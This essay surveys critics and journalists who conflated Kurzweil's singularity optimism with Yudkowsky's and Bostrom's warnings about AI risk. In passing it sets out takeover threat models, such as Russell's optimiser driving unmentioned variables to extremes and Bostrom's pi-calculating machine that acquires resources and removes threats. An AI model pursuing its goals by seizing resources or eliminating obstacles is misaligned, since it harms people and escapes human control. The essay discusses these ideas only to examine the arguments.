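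Kaj Sotala also questioned Brooks's confidence. Brooks had cited a study by Sotala and Stuart Armstrong of 95 predictions of human-level AI. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and forecasters tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will happen. Sotala found it curious that Brooks then wrote that such AI was too far off to worry about, because someone who doesn't know the date can't rule out an early one. Given METR's time horizons, Brooks's estimate of centuries looks like a poor forecast of AI's abilities, but he was forecasting its intentions, which time horizons don't measure.

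### Machines without malice

Searle's main objection concerned consciousness rather than dates. He argued that a computer has no consciousness and therefore no real motives, so it cannot be malicious, and an uprising of malicious machines is "not a real danger". Brooks made a similar point, writing that an AI would need both an intent and an understanding of people before it could be evil to them.

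Bostrom had not predicted malice. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning that it left open whether the machine has any experiences. In a footnote he added that whether it could truly intend anything seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage. Bensinger replied with one of Searle's own examples, the chess computer Deep Blue, which Searle said could not literally play chess because it was not conscious of playing. Bensinger asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steered a robotic knight that could crush them. They would want to know how good it was at winning, and wouldn't much care whether it was really playing. He also cited a real case from 2012, when faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million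 without any ill will.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who shares Bostrom's concern, explained in a reply to Brooks and others how such harm could come about. If a system controls n variables but its designer's objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may slightly improve it. If a manager asked such a system to maximize a factory's output and forgot to mention the river next door, it would use the river in whatever way raised output. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

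The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In 2017, Shermer used the passage to argue that there was little to fear. It is an odd choice, because Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. As Bensinger replied, Pinker overlooked what a machine might do to reach its goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi still has reason to acquire resources and remove threats.

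Neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil expects machines to hate people, so these critics did not get that idea by confusing the two men. They probably got it elsewhere, and the films Brooks himself lists, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *I, Robot*, are a likely source.

Searle's premise weakens Kurzweil's case much more than that of the author he was reviewing. A machine that steers the world towards the wrong outcome is dangerous whether or not it has experiences. Kurzweil, however, expects people to become largely nonbiological and still be themselves, which would be a bad outcome for them if the new parts were not conscious. A related problem with Kurzweil's "utopian dream" had been described in an earlier essay in The New York Review of Books. If someone copies his mind onto better hardware and leaves his old body alive, it is unclear which one is him, or who would own his house if he made a thousand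 copies. J. Mark Bishop, a researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, separated the two issues more clearly than Searle did. He argued that computers will never replicate all human mental faculties, and that even such limited machines might threaten humanity's existence.

### The church of Singularitarians

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, likened belief in the singularity to a religion in his spring 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He attributed three dogmas to "Singularitarians": that superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future, that it could well come to dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a duty to prevent it or make sure it is benign. Yudkowsky or Bostrom would have recognized most of the content, though they might have objected to the tone.

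Floridi then wrote that when their other arguments fail, Singularitarians turn to Moore's Law, which is Kurzweil's evidence. He answered with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, so if the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential often flattens into an S-shaped curve, and Floridi suspected that Singularitarians would find such a curve blasphemous. This objection doesn't work even against Kurzweil, because his theory already allows for such curves.

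Floridi named Gates, Hawking and Musk as members of the church, but he did not quote any of them relying on Moore's Law. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who had said in 2013 that many people in AI thought a computer was within five years of passing the Turing test. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a Turing test competition by July 2018, and wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would take the bet. Schmidt had at least talked about the Turing test, but the danger Musk warned of did not depend on a result by 2018, so Musk could have lost the bet without changing his mind.

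Floridi's 2016 version of the essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, defines Singularitarians more fairly, as people who believe in "true AI" and in Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both fit this definition. Floridi doubted true AI on the grounds that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. This criticism, if correct, would have counted against both men because it challenged a belief they shared.

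In the newspaper article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race, but added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The comparison works only if the reader already thinks the two are about equally likely, and Hawking obviously didn't.

Floridi had been classified this way himself when Searle reviewed his book together with Bostrom's and accused Floridi of believing in true AI too. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He complained in his own essay that anyone who tried to explain the middle position to Searle would be crucified alongside the Singularitarians.

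Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, made the plainest misattribution in a reply to Musk's 2017 speech to American state governors. Howard wrote that people rarely spell out the argument for existential risk. He took the basic idea to be that AI would soon overtake human intelligence, "as futurist Ray Kurzweil has long been predicting", and would then decide to keep people as pets or exterminate them. Bostrom had spelled out the argument in a book three years earlier, and it did not depend on Kurzweil's forecast.

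People who defended the warnings sometimes made the same mistake. The Next Web (2016) published a reply to Floridi that based the danger on "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and called those who couldn't see it naive or wilfully ignorant. Anyone who first met the risk argument there could reasonably have concluded that it depended on Kurzweil's exponential curve. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe progress in AI as "exponential and unpredictable". The pairing is awkward because Kurzweil relies on exponential trends because he thinks they make progress predictable.

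David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, traced the alarm of 2023 to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) explains the speed of AI research without invoking a singularity. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun immediately, and compete on public leaderboards, so a good idea spreads almost at once. Outsiders see the steady flow of innovations and imagine that a mysterious power has emerged. Donoho thought they were ready to believe this because Kurzweil had introduced them to the idea of the singularity and Yudkowsky had then drawn attention to the alignment problem.

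Read as a claim about influence, Donoho's account groups the two ideas by origin. It is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence about what people had read. The details are weaker. Donoho dates Kurzweil's singularity to around 2030, about 15 years too early, perhaps because he was thinking of the forecast of human-level AI for 2029. He describes alignment as the worry that AI will surpass people and then "be cruel to us", an idea Bensinger had tried to dispel eight years earlier. He also wrote that the counter-arguments had not spread as widely, although Brooks, Searle, Floridi and Shermer had all published theirs by 2017, some of them in magazines for the general public.

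Donoho may still be right about why AI research moves quickly, but that would not weaken the risk argument, because an AI's goals matter just as much if good research habits produced it. He observes that a script can often fetch the data, rerun an experiment and try new variations without a scientist. Someone who worries about machines doing AI research would find this more alarming than reassuring.

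### Shermer's division

In a 2017 article for *Skeptic*, Shermer placed Kurzweil among the "AI Utopians", discussed the doomsayers separately, and added that most AI scientists belonged to neither group and spent their time making machines slightly smarter. The same issue, Volume 22 Number 2, also included Matthew Graves's article *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. Graves used no growth curve and gave no date. He reasoned that if there is nothing magical about the brain, people can imagine eventually building machines with the same abilities, and he admitted that nobody knew how many pieces of the puzzle were missing.

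Shermer argued against worrying because no prediction of an apocalypse had ever come true, and because AI was improving so gradually that engineers would have plenty of time to build in safeguards. He also argued, citing the science writer Michael Chorost, that a machine would need emotions before it could want anything. The record of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it seems, since no one would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The argument from gradual progress is better, but it depends on how fast AI would improve once it could help design its successors.

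Émile P. Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Torres borrowed an example from the scholar Olle Häggström, who had asked whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. Torres also noted that people wipe out ant colonies when they build suburbs, without hating ants. On speed, Torres argued that AI is unlike other technologies because cars cannot design better cars. But Torres also wrote that software could already design software better than people could, which was much too strong a claim for 2017.

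Torres also accused Shermer of a false dichotomy, since Kurzweil has expressed serious concern about superintelligence, and Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky have all described how a superintelligence with the right goals could create a better world than anyone has imagined. Torres is right about this, and it would be wrong to call Yudkowsky an enemy of advanced technology. But Shermer's division is still a good account of what each man expects if nobody changes course. Torres agreed with Bostrom that the "default outcome" of superintelligence is doom, which Kurzweil has never accepted. Shermer made the same distinction again in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, where he quoted Yudkowsky's 2023 prediction that everyone on Earth would die if someone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions.

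### Doubts about runaway growth

A critic can attack both arguments at once without misrepresenting either. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, Brooks (2015) blamed the same error for exaggerated hopes and fears. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, developed this kind of objection in more detail.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) began by noting that optimists and pessimists both often appeal to a singularity. He named Kurzweil, who had popularized the idea, and Bostrom, who had warned about it. He attacked the premise that the intelligence of a machine able to redesign itself would grow exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

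Walsh started with two mathematical quibbles. First, an exponential function such as 2ᵗ has no true singularity, unlike 1/(1 − t), whose value is undefined at t = 1. Second, whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how people measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

He then gave six arguments against runaway growth, most of which concern the step from an intelligent machine to one that keeps improving itself. A dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and machines may have the same trouble. By 2016 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had greatly improved speech recognition, but improvements to deep learning itself still had to come from researchers rather than from the improved systems.

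Walsh also expected diminishing returns. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a machine can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. This is the k = ½ case in Yudkowsky's model. Physics or the difficulty of some problems might impose other limits, though Walsh conceded that these could be far above human intelligence.

Walsh's point about deep learning is now more dated than his others. If Kokotajlo is right about how much AI speeds up programmers, machines now help people improve machines. But Walsh's doubt about diminishing returns remains, because nobody has shown that each gain will make the next one larger.

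Walsh's arguments do not refute everything on either side. If both sides gave up the idea of a runaway machine, Kurzweil could keep his forecasts for the price of computing, and risk advocates would still face superhuman AI within a few decades, by Walsh's own estimate, with no guarantee that its makers would get its goals right. But people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes. Walsh thought the effect on society might then be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predicted.

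Walsh made one small mistake when he gave Kurzweil's date of 2045 and then defined the singularity as the moment a machine begins to redesign itself, which is not what Kurzweil expects in that year. But he resisted grouping ideas by their origin. He regretted that people had come to associate the singularity with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, because this distracted them from the question about machines.

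The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad was more careful about whose argument he was attacking. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he credits Vinge and Kurzweil with bringing the idea to the public, but directs his criticism at Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had defended it at length. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks whether it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent.

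This requires very rapid growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years would take 20. Many defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date, like Walsh's function 1/(1 − t). In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its original level at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which world population grew hyperbolically and became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

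Thorstad thinks AI research will slow down too, because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell, by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's Law only by using far more labour and capital.

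This evidence also weakens Kurzweil's argument, although Thorstad was not writing about him. Kurzweil's model allowed for growing budgets, but budgets can't grow faster than the economy for ever. The evidence weakens the risk argument most where it predicts an explosion within months, and less where it predicts a slower rise to superhuman ability that still ends badly. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their pace since 2024, they would increase a thousandfold in under two and a half years. But time horizons don't measure intelligence, and Thorstad mainly warns against expecting fast growth to continue just because it has begun.

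In one sentence he does group Yudkowsky's institute with Singularity University, a school Kurzweil helped found, as places that studied the hypothesis. His argument does not depend on that sentence.

### Newport's dinosaurs

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, attacked the risk argument in 2025 without mentioning Kurzweil. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* responded to Yudkowsky's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had explained why superintelligent machines would be dangerous, but according to Newport he never explained how anyone would build them. Newport compared this to a scientist who spends an hour telling a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why he thought anyone was about to clone one.

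According to Newport, several overlapping groups in the technology world took up rational thinking in the early 2000s, and some of their members became interested in threats to human existence. For years these people, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, asked what would happen if a superintelligence existed. He says that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many of them began to assume that one would exist, without a new argument to justify the change. Newport groups the risk advocates only with one another, based on their shared origin, and he directs his objection at people who hold the view he attacks.

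He also reports their usual answer, Good's chain of ever smarter machines. Newport calls this a sleight of hand, because nobody knows how to make current AI powerful enough to start the process. As evidence, he wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. This claim was already doubtful in 2025, given METR's time horizons for that year's best systems.

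A safety researcher replied in the comments. He agreed with Newport that language models would not lead to superintelligence, but thought Newport was wrong to dismiss the subject. He argued that human brains can do things language models can't, using algorithms that researchers have not yet discovered but eventually could. Engineers could then run those algorithms on much faster chips, which would produce superintelligence even if no machine ever improved itself. He thought a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years was a reasonable guess, and pointed out that people plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure without waiting for proof.

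The researcher's case does not depend on Kurzweil's dates or Good's intelligence explosion, so Walsh's and Thorstad's doubts about growth do not weaken it. Newport could answer it by showing that nobody will be able to reproduce what brains do, or that the chance of anyone doing so within 20 years is negligible. His remarks about coding models would not have shown either of these things, even if they had been accurate.

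## How journalists and popular authors merged them

Many people who know about the singularity have never read a book by Kurzweil or Bostrom, and have met the idea only in magazines and newspapers. Kurzweil prompted the fears expressed in one of the most widely discussed articles on the dangers of technology.

### Joy's alarm

In his April 2000 cover essay for Wired, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, he came to this view after talking with Kurzweil and reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He worried most about self-replication, because a badly designed machine that copies itself could spread faster than people could destroy it.

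In 2000, Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast but drew the opposite moral from it. His fears rested on the same curves as Kurzweil's hopes, because without Kurzweil's timetable there was much less reason to give up whole fields of research at once. The argument Yudkowsky later made does not include a timetable. Joy's fear also had little to do with a machine's goals. An engineered virus, for example, could kill millions of people without having goals in the relevant sense.

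Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these technologies were inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of a halt to research. In the same month Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported Joy's warning for a Princeton newspaper under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" The heading fits the dispute between Kurzweil and Joy, who broadly agreed about what was coming, but it leaves out anyone who doubts the forecast. It also encourages readers to think of Kurzweil's future as a single story with two possible endings, one happy and one unhappy.

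### Friendly AI as a human-interest story

A year later, Wired reported on the Friendly AI guidelines of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote to the reporter, Declan McCullagh, on 19 April 2001, and McCullagh sent part of the letter to his own mailing list as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky liked the article's title, "Making HAL your Pal", and its summary, but he worried about the first sentence, which said he had devoted his young life to "an undeniably unusual pursuit".

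He complained that readers learned about his history, other people's opinions of the singularity and who had invented it, but not what it was or what Friendly AI specifically involved. He thought even a short remark would have intrigued them, such as that the AI wants to be friendly and nobody imposes friendliness on it. He would rather be "just another author's name on the page" than let his life story get in the way.

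The omission he complained about makes it easier to mistake him for a follower of Kurzweil, though he does not accuse McCullagh of that mistake in the published part of the letter. A reader who learns that a clever young man wants to make superintelligent machines friendly, but learns nothing about how, cannot tell his project from any other hopeful project involving superintelligent machines.

On 3 May 2001, Kurzweil's website carried *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that referred readers to the Singularity Institute for more information. The site had posted Kurzweil's reply to Joy less than a month earlier. A reporter who found both there could reasonably have assumed that Kurzweil and the institute were allies, and to some extent they were.

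Yudkowsky did not think he and Kurzweil were doing the same thing. In June 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil on a mailing list for helping people understand the singularity. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, answered that Kurzweil cared only about predicting it. Whenever he and Kurzweil talked, he wrote, the idea of influencing it met with "blank incomprehension". This seems unfair to Kurzweil, who had published his proposals for guidelines and oversight less than two years earlier. But it shows that Yudkowsky was telling people about the disagreement six years before the best-documented case of a journalist missing it, though on a mailing list where few journalists were likely to look.

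### Horgan's mistake

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Christof Koch among the contributors, and mentions a downloadable poster showing who was who in "Singularityland". The journalist John Horgan argued in the issue that consciousness was too difficult to recreate in a computer any time soon. He also discussed the subject with IEEE Spectrum's executive editor on a Scientific American podcast, *One Singular Sensation*, whose description defined the coming singularity as the point where computers will allegedly attain consciousness and superintelligence. Under that definition, Horgan's argument about consciousness would have looked like an argument against the whole idea.

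Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky the same month for the video conversation website Bloggingheads.tv. Horgan later wrote that the interview "didn't go well" because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of "Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil". He had since concluded that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower".

During the conversation Horgan raised the charge that the singularity was an apocalyptic religion. That charge applies about as well to predictions of doom as to predictions of bliss, so he could make it against Yudkowsky without discovering his mistake. His other objections that year applied only to Kurzweil. Later in 2008 he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of people at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, an event he recalls in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025). Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating progress. Horgan answered that scientists had made little or no headway against cancer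 and schizophrenia, and did not know how brains make minds.

Horgan's points are good objections to Kurzweil's belief in general acceleration and his plan to copy the brain. They do very little to weaken Yudkowsky's case that AI is dangerous, which depends on neither. Even if oncologists learned nothing new for fifty years, a machine that could do AI research might still redesign itself.

Because of his assumption, Horgan misrepresented Yudkowsky and also didn't raise the objections most likely to trouble him. If Horgan had known whose views he was examining, he might have asked why each improvement should make the next one larger, or why the methods that control weak systems should fail on strong ones. Yudkowsky himself says he could be wrong on both points.

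Traces of the mistake survived even in Horgan's later, written interview with Yudkowsky. When Horgan asked whether he had a shot at becoming a "superintelligent cyborg", Yudkowsky wanted to know why Horgan had tacked on the cyborg. He did not want to be one. He cited a rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, but people often think they are when the extra detail makes a better story. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts estimated the probability of a breakdown of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of both that breakdown and a Russian invasion of Poland, and rated it higher.

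The rule helps explain what goes wrong when a writer merges the two ideas. Suppose a sceptic gives even odds to each of three claims: machines will some day do AI research better than people, people will merge with machines, and medicine will abolish death. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. The sceptic would be right to reject the three together, but the first claim, which matters most to Yudkowsky, would still have even odds.

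Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, made a similar point when Horgan asked whether she believed in the singularity. She compared it to being asked whether she "believed in" robotic trucking. She was confident that driverless lorries would replace human drivers, but she would hesitate to say yes if there were a doctrine called "robotruckism" with its own economics and sociology. She likewise expected an intelligence explosion with confidence, but was less sure of the other ideas people had attached to the word "singularity".

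According to Horgan's own account, this is a misattribution, and he deserves credit for reporting it. His mistake was understandable because Yudkowsky's institute had "Singularity" in its name and organised the Summit at which Kurzweil was the star speaker.

### Coverage in the Summit years

The New Atlantis (2009) covered the next Summit, in New York, in a series of blog posts. Kurzweil spoke on both days, and an audience member wrote on Twitter that he was starting to feel he could repeat the speech word for word. The reporter concluded that "the people are here for the man, not for the ideas". Kurzweil did say that the best way to ensure future AI systems follow the values we want is to have those values now. Risk advocates would regard this as at best a partial answer, because people can have excellent values and still fail to build them into a machine.

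The New Atlantis began its account of Yudkowsky's talk, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", by reporting that he started with "how stupid people are". It then disputed his example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake about added details that he would later explain to Horgan. The reporter called the example ridiculous because plausible does not mean probable. That is very nearly Yudkowsky's point, since people commit the fallacy because they treat a plausible story as a probable one. The account explained the giant risks only after this dispute.

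Glenn Beck, the American conservative broadcaster, combined the two camps more smoothly in a popular text. A post on a forum for Yudkowsky's readers, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, reproduced a long passage from it. Beck compares the growth of knowledge to compound interest and repeats Kurzweil's claim that this century will bring twenty thousand years of progress. He mentions that many experts have criticised Kurzweil's methods, answers them with a review of technological trends by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, and then describes Kurzweil's predictions of translation tools and house-cleaning robots. The post's title indicates that Beck also cited people from the Singularity Institute, but the reasons this passage gives to expect a transformed world are Kurzweil's. A reader could easily suppose that the Singularity Institute's researchers relied on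 them too.

By 2015 the best-known warning about superintelligence was now Bostrom's. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, quoted his comparison of humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to "small children playing with a bomb". It then traced his ideas to transhumanism, which it described as a fractious and quasi-utopian movement whose members expected accelerating technology to lead to the Singularity. Grouping him with that movement by the origin of his ideas is accurate, since he had been a leading transhumanist. It is also fair to him, because the profile presents his warning in his own words before describing his former associates.

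All of these pieces mention Kurzweil, or the movement he made famous, before they reach the warning. Not all of them make a mistake, and those that do don't all make the same one. We would need to count many more articles to know how common this order was.

### The rapture of the nerds

"The rapture of the nerds" is an old joke about the singularity. It refers to the Rapture, when some evangelical Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. In *Kamp Kurzweil* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion of Singularity University, one reader wrote that the university's supporters reminded him of young Christians longing for the Rapture.

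More careful writers have developed the comparison. Daily Grail, a website about fringe science and religion, suggested that the singularity offers salvation to materialists, Kurzweil in particular, who face death without believing in an afterlife. It also reported that Horgan had attacked "Kurzweil's cult" in Scientific American after a feature in The New York Times. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argued that asking whether Kurzweil's forecast is true misunderstands what a prophecy is for. In its view, a prophecy, like science fiction, can be false about the future and still reveal what its author thinks about human beings.

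Critics use the same vocabulary for people who expect a disaster. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, called the argument of the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* a "technofuturist version of Pascal's wager". The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Amor Mundi (2009), a blog hostile to futurism, said in a single sentence that no serious person took Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler or the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey seriously. An earlier discussion on the blog, preserved in Amor Mundi (2007), included the charge that talk of an intelligence explosion was "transcendentalizing". A defender replied point by point that the substance was far more plausible than any religious claim.

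The religious label can be applied to both Kurzweil's optimism and the warnings about superintelligence because religions have both a heaven and a hell. Anyone in a small group that expects an enormous change will resemble a religious believer in some way. A physicist who said in 1939 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city would also have resembled a prophet of the apocalypse, but that would have been a poor reason to ignore him.

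Pascal's wager is a more precise comparison, but it fits less well. The wager depends on a tiny probability and an enormous stake, and neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky thinks the future he predicts has a tiny probability. Yudkowsky described two possible worlds to Horgan. In one, his institute's work turns out to be unnecessary. In the other, which he thought was the probable one, people save children from malaria, but a misaligned AI kills those children when they are grown. He may be badly wrong, but he isn't asking anyone to act on a negligible chance. The comparison does apply to anyone who concedes that the chance is negligible and demands action anyway.

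Yudkowsky gave his general reply to the charge that belief in the singularity is religious when Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked him why that description was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. Even if only foolish people believe there are goblins in the closet, he argued, one has to open it and look to find out whether they are right.

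An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that 30% of the people who write about superintelligence are escapists, and that the figure would be the same whether or not self-improving machines take off. A critic who meets an escapist then learns nothing about whether the machines will take off. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the meeting might make the critic want to keep his distance from the belief, but that would not be evidence against it.

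The reply is right about arguments whose premises anyone can check, but it is less convincing when the only evidence is somebody's conviction. Yudkowsky's own treatment of religion shows why. He told Horgan that Mormons learn to expect a burning sensation in their hearts if the Book of Mormon is true. People who expect a sensation may well feel it whether or not the book is true, so the sensation is weak evidence. This psychological explanation is a good one because it accounts for the supposed evidence.

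So a critic's appeal to motive is more relevant to some parts of an argument than to others. Kurzweil's wish to live for ever doesn't change the price of the 49 calculators and computers on his chart. He offers much less support for his assurance that superintelligent machines will count as human and will therefore treat people well, so it is reasonable to ask whether he believes it because he would like it to be true. Likewise, Yudkowsky's temperament is relevant to his judgement that the catastrophic world is the probable one, to the extent that this judgement rests on his intuition.

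### Shared roots as a political charge

Several later writers grouped Kurzweil and Bostrom together for political reasons, though they knew that Kurzweil looked forward to superintelligence and Bostrom feared it. Pointing out that the two men disagree is therefore not an adequate response to these writers.

*The Singularity Prophets* (Lee, 2020), a *Current Affairs* essay, first correctly credits Kurzweil with popularising a utopian future of superintelligent machines and Bostrom with persuading people to take an intelligence explosion seriously as a threat. It then connects the two men through transhumanism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel all hoped that technology would greatly lengthen life. Lee acknowledges that Bostrom no longer calls himself a transhumanist.

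Lee mistakenly uses "singularity" for both Kurzweil's utopia and the apocalypse that Bostrom's readers fear. He also summarises the case for danger as a conjecture from Moore's Law and continual progress in AI, which makes Bostrom's warning look more dependent on hardware trends than it is. The Center for Genetics and Society republished the beginning of the essay, which is mostly about Bostrom and Tegmark, but illustrated it with a picture of Kurzweil.

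Lee's main complaint is about attention, and neither slip affects it. Famous men were calling a hypothetical machine the most important issue of the age while software was already helping police and employers to watch people and search engines were returning racist results. According to Current Affairs, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* gives algorithmic bias only a handful of its 300 pages. Lee suspects that technology executives and their admirers took up the hypothetical danger because the public was beginning to hold the executives to account. In Lee's view, that danger puts the Google manager and the badly paid data worker equally at risk and shifts the blame to the machine.

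The complaint about attention could be right even if superintelligence is a serious danger. Lee's explanation of the timing is weaker. His own essay names Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as one of the researchers who said the danger was of minimal concern. If fear of superintelligence were mainly a way for technology companies to change the subject, Facebook would have had as much reason as any of them to encourage it. Lee's other example was Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

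Lee's best observation is about a belief the two sides do share. He finds an "unrelenting faith in the machine" in the warnings, because those who issue them often add that AI will solve nearly everything else if people can align it with human interests. Optimists and risk advocates both talk this way, and anyone who thinks that poverty or racism needs a political remedy can object to both without treating their positions as the same.

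In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres named the grouping the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism (the movement of Yudkowsky's followers), effective altruism (a movement to do good as efficiently as possible) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and values, that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that talk of making it "safe" helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms.

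In 2017, Torres reminded Shermer that Bostrom and Yudkowsky also hope for a wonderful future. By 2024 the same observation, though still true, had become part of an accusation. A historian who wants to know why rich people began to fund superintelligence, or whose welfare they had in mind, has good reason to study the whole bundle.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for and what load it must bear, but nobody can properly test a general intelligence because nobody has specified what it is for. They conclude that researchers should build systems with defined tasks instead. This criticism targets a shared premise, so it counts against both Kurzweil's confidence and any risk advocate who expects to certify a superintelligence as safe. Yudkowsky might welcome part of it, since he now wants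 nobody to build a superintelligence. For the same reason, he fits badly into an account in which the bundle pushes everyone towards building one.

Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) had already given the usual reply to arguments that judge an idea by who holds it. It criticized an article that sorted futurists by whether they believed in a singularity and whether they were optimists. In the blog's hostile summary, the article rejected three of the four resulting groups because many of their members were white men who had never suffered oppression, and accepted the fourth, which expects no singularity and a bad future, because it had more women, gay men and people of colour. Slate Star Codex objected that almost none of this was about the future. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is a prominent member of Yudkowsky's circle and so had an interest in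 the outcome, but by his own reasoning that doesn't affect whether the objection is right. The article had kept the optimistic and pessimistic believers in a singularity apart, but by his account it dismissed both without examining their claims.

Alexander's reply also has a limit. A movement's membership can help explain which risks it overlooks and who benefits from its advice, even though it can't settle whether a machine will improve itself. Lee, Gebru and Torres have good reason to ask those questions, but their argument would be weaker if they offered the answers as evidence that no superintelligence is coming.

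### Two verdicts from October 2025

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacked all these ideas in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Horgan praised it that October in the column where he recalled his debate with Kurzweil. According to Horgan, Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible, whether they are desirable, and what their promoters really want. Whether they are possible is a factual question, so Yudkowsky's complaint about psychoanalysis doesn't apply to the whole book.

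Horgan thinks the motives matter because the believers are now powerful. In 2008 he treated the singularity as a joke. By 2025 some of the richest men in the world were spending fortunes on versions of it and had friends in the White House. Becker shows a clip of Sam Altman saying that climate change will not be particularly hard to deal with once there is a powerful superintelligence. Horgan answers that the data centres needed to run AI are making climate change worse in the meantime. That is a strong argument about policy, and it holds whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

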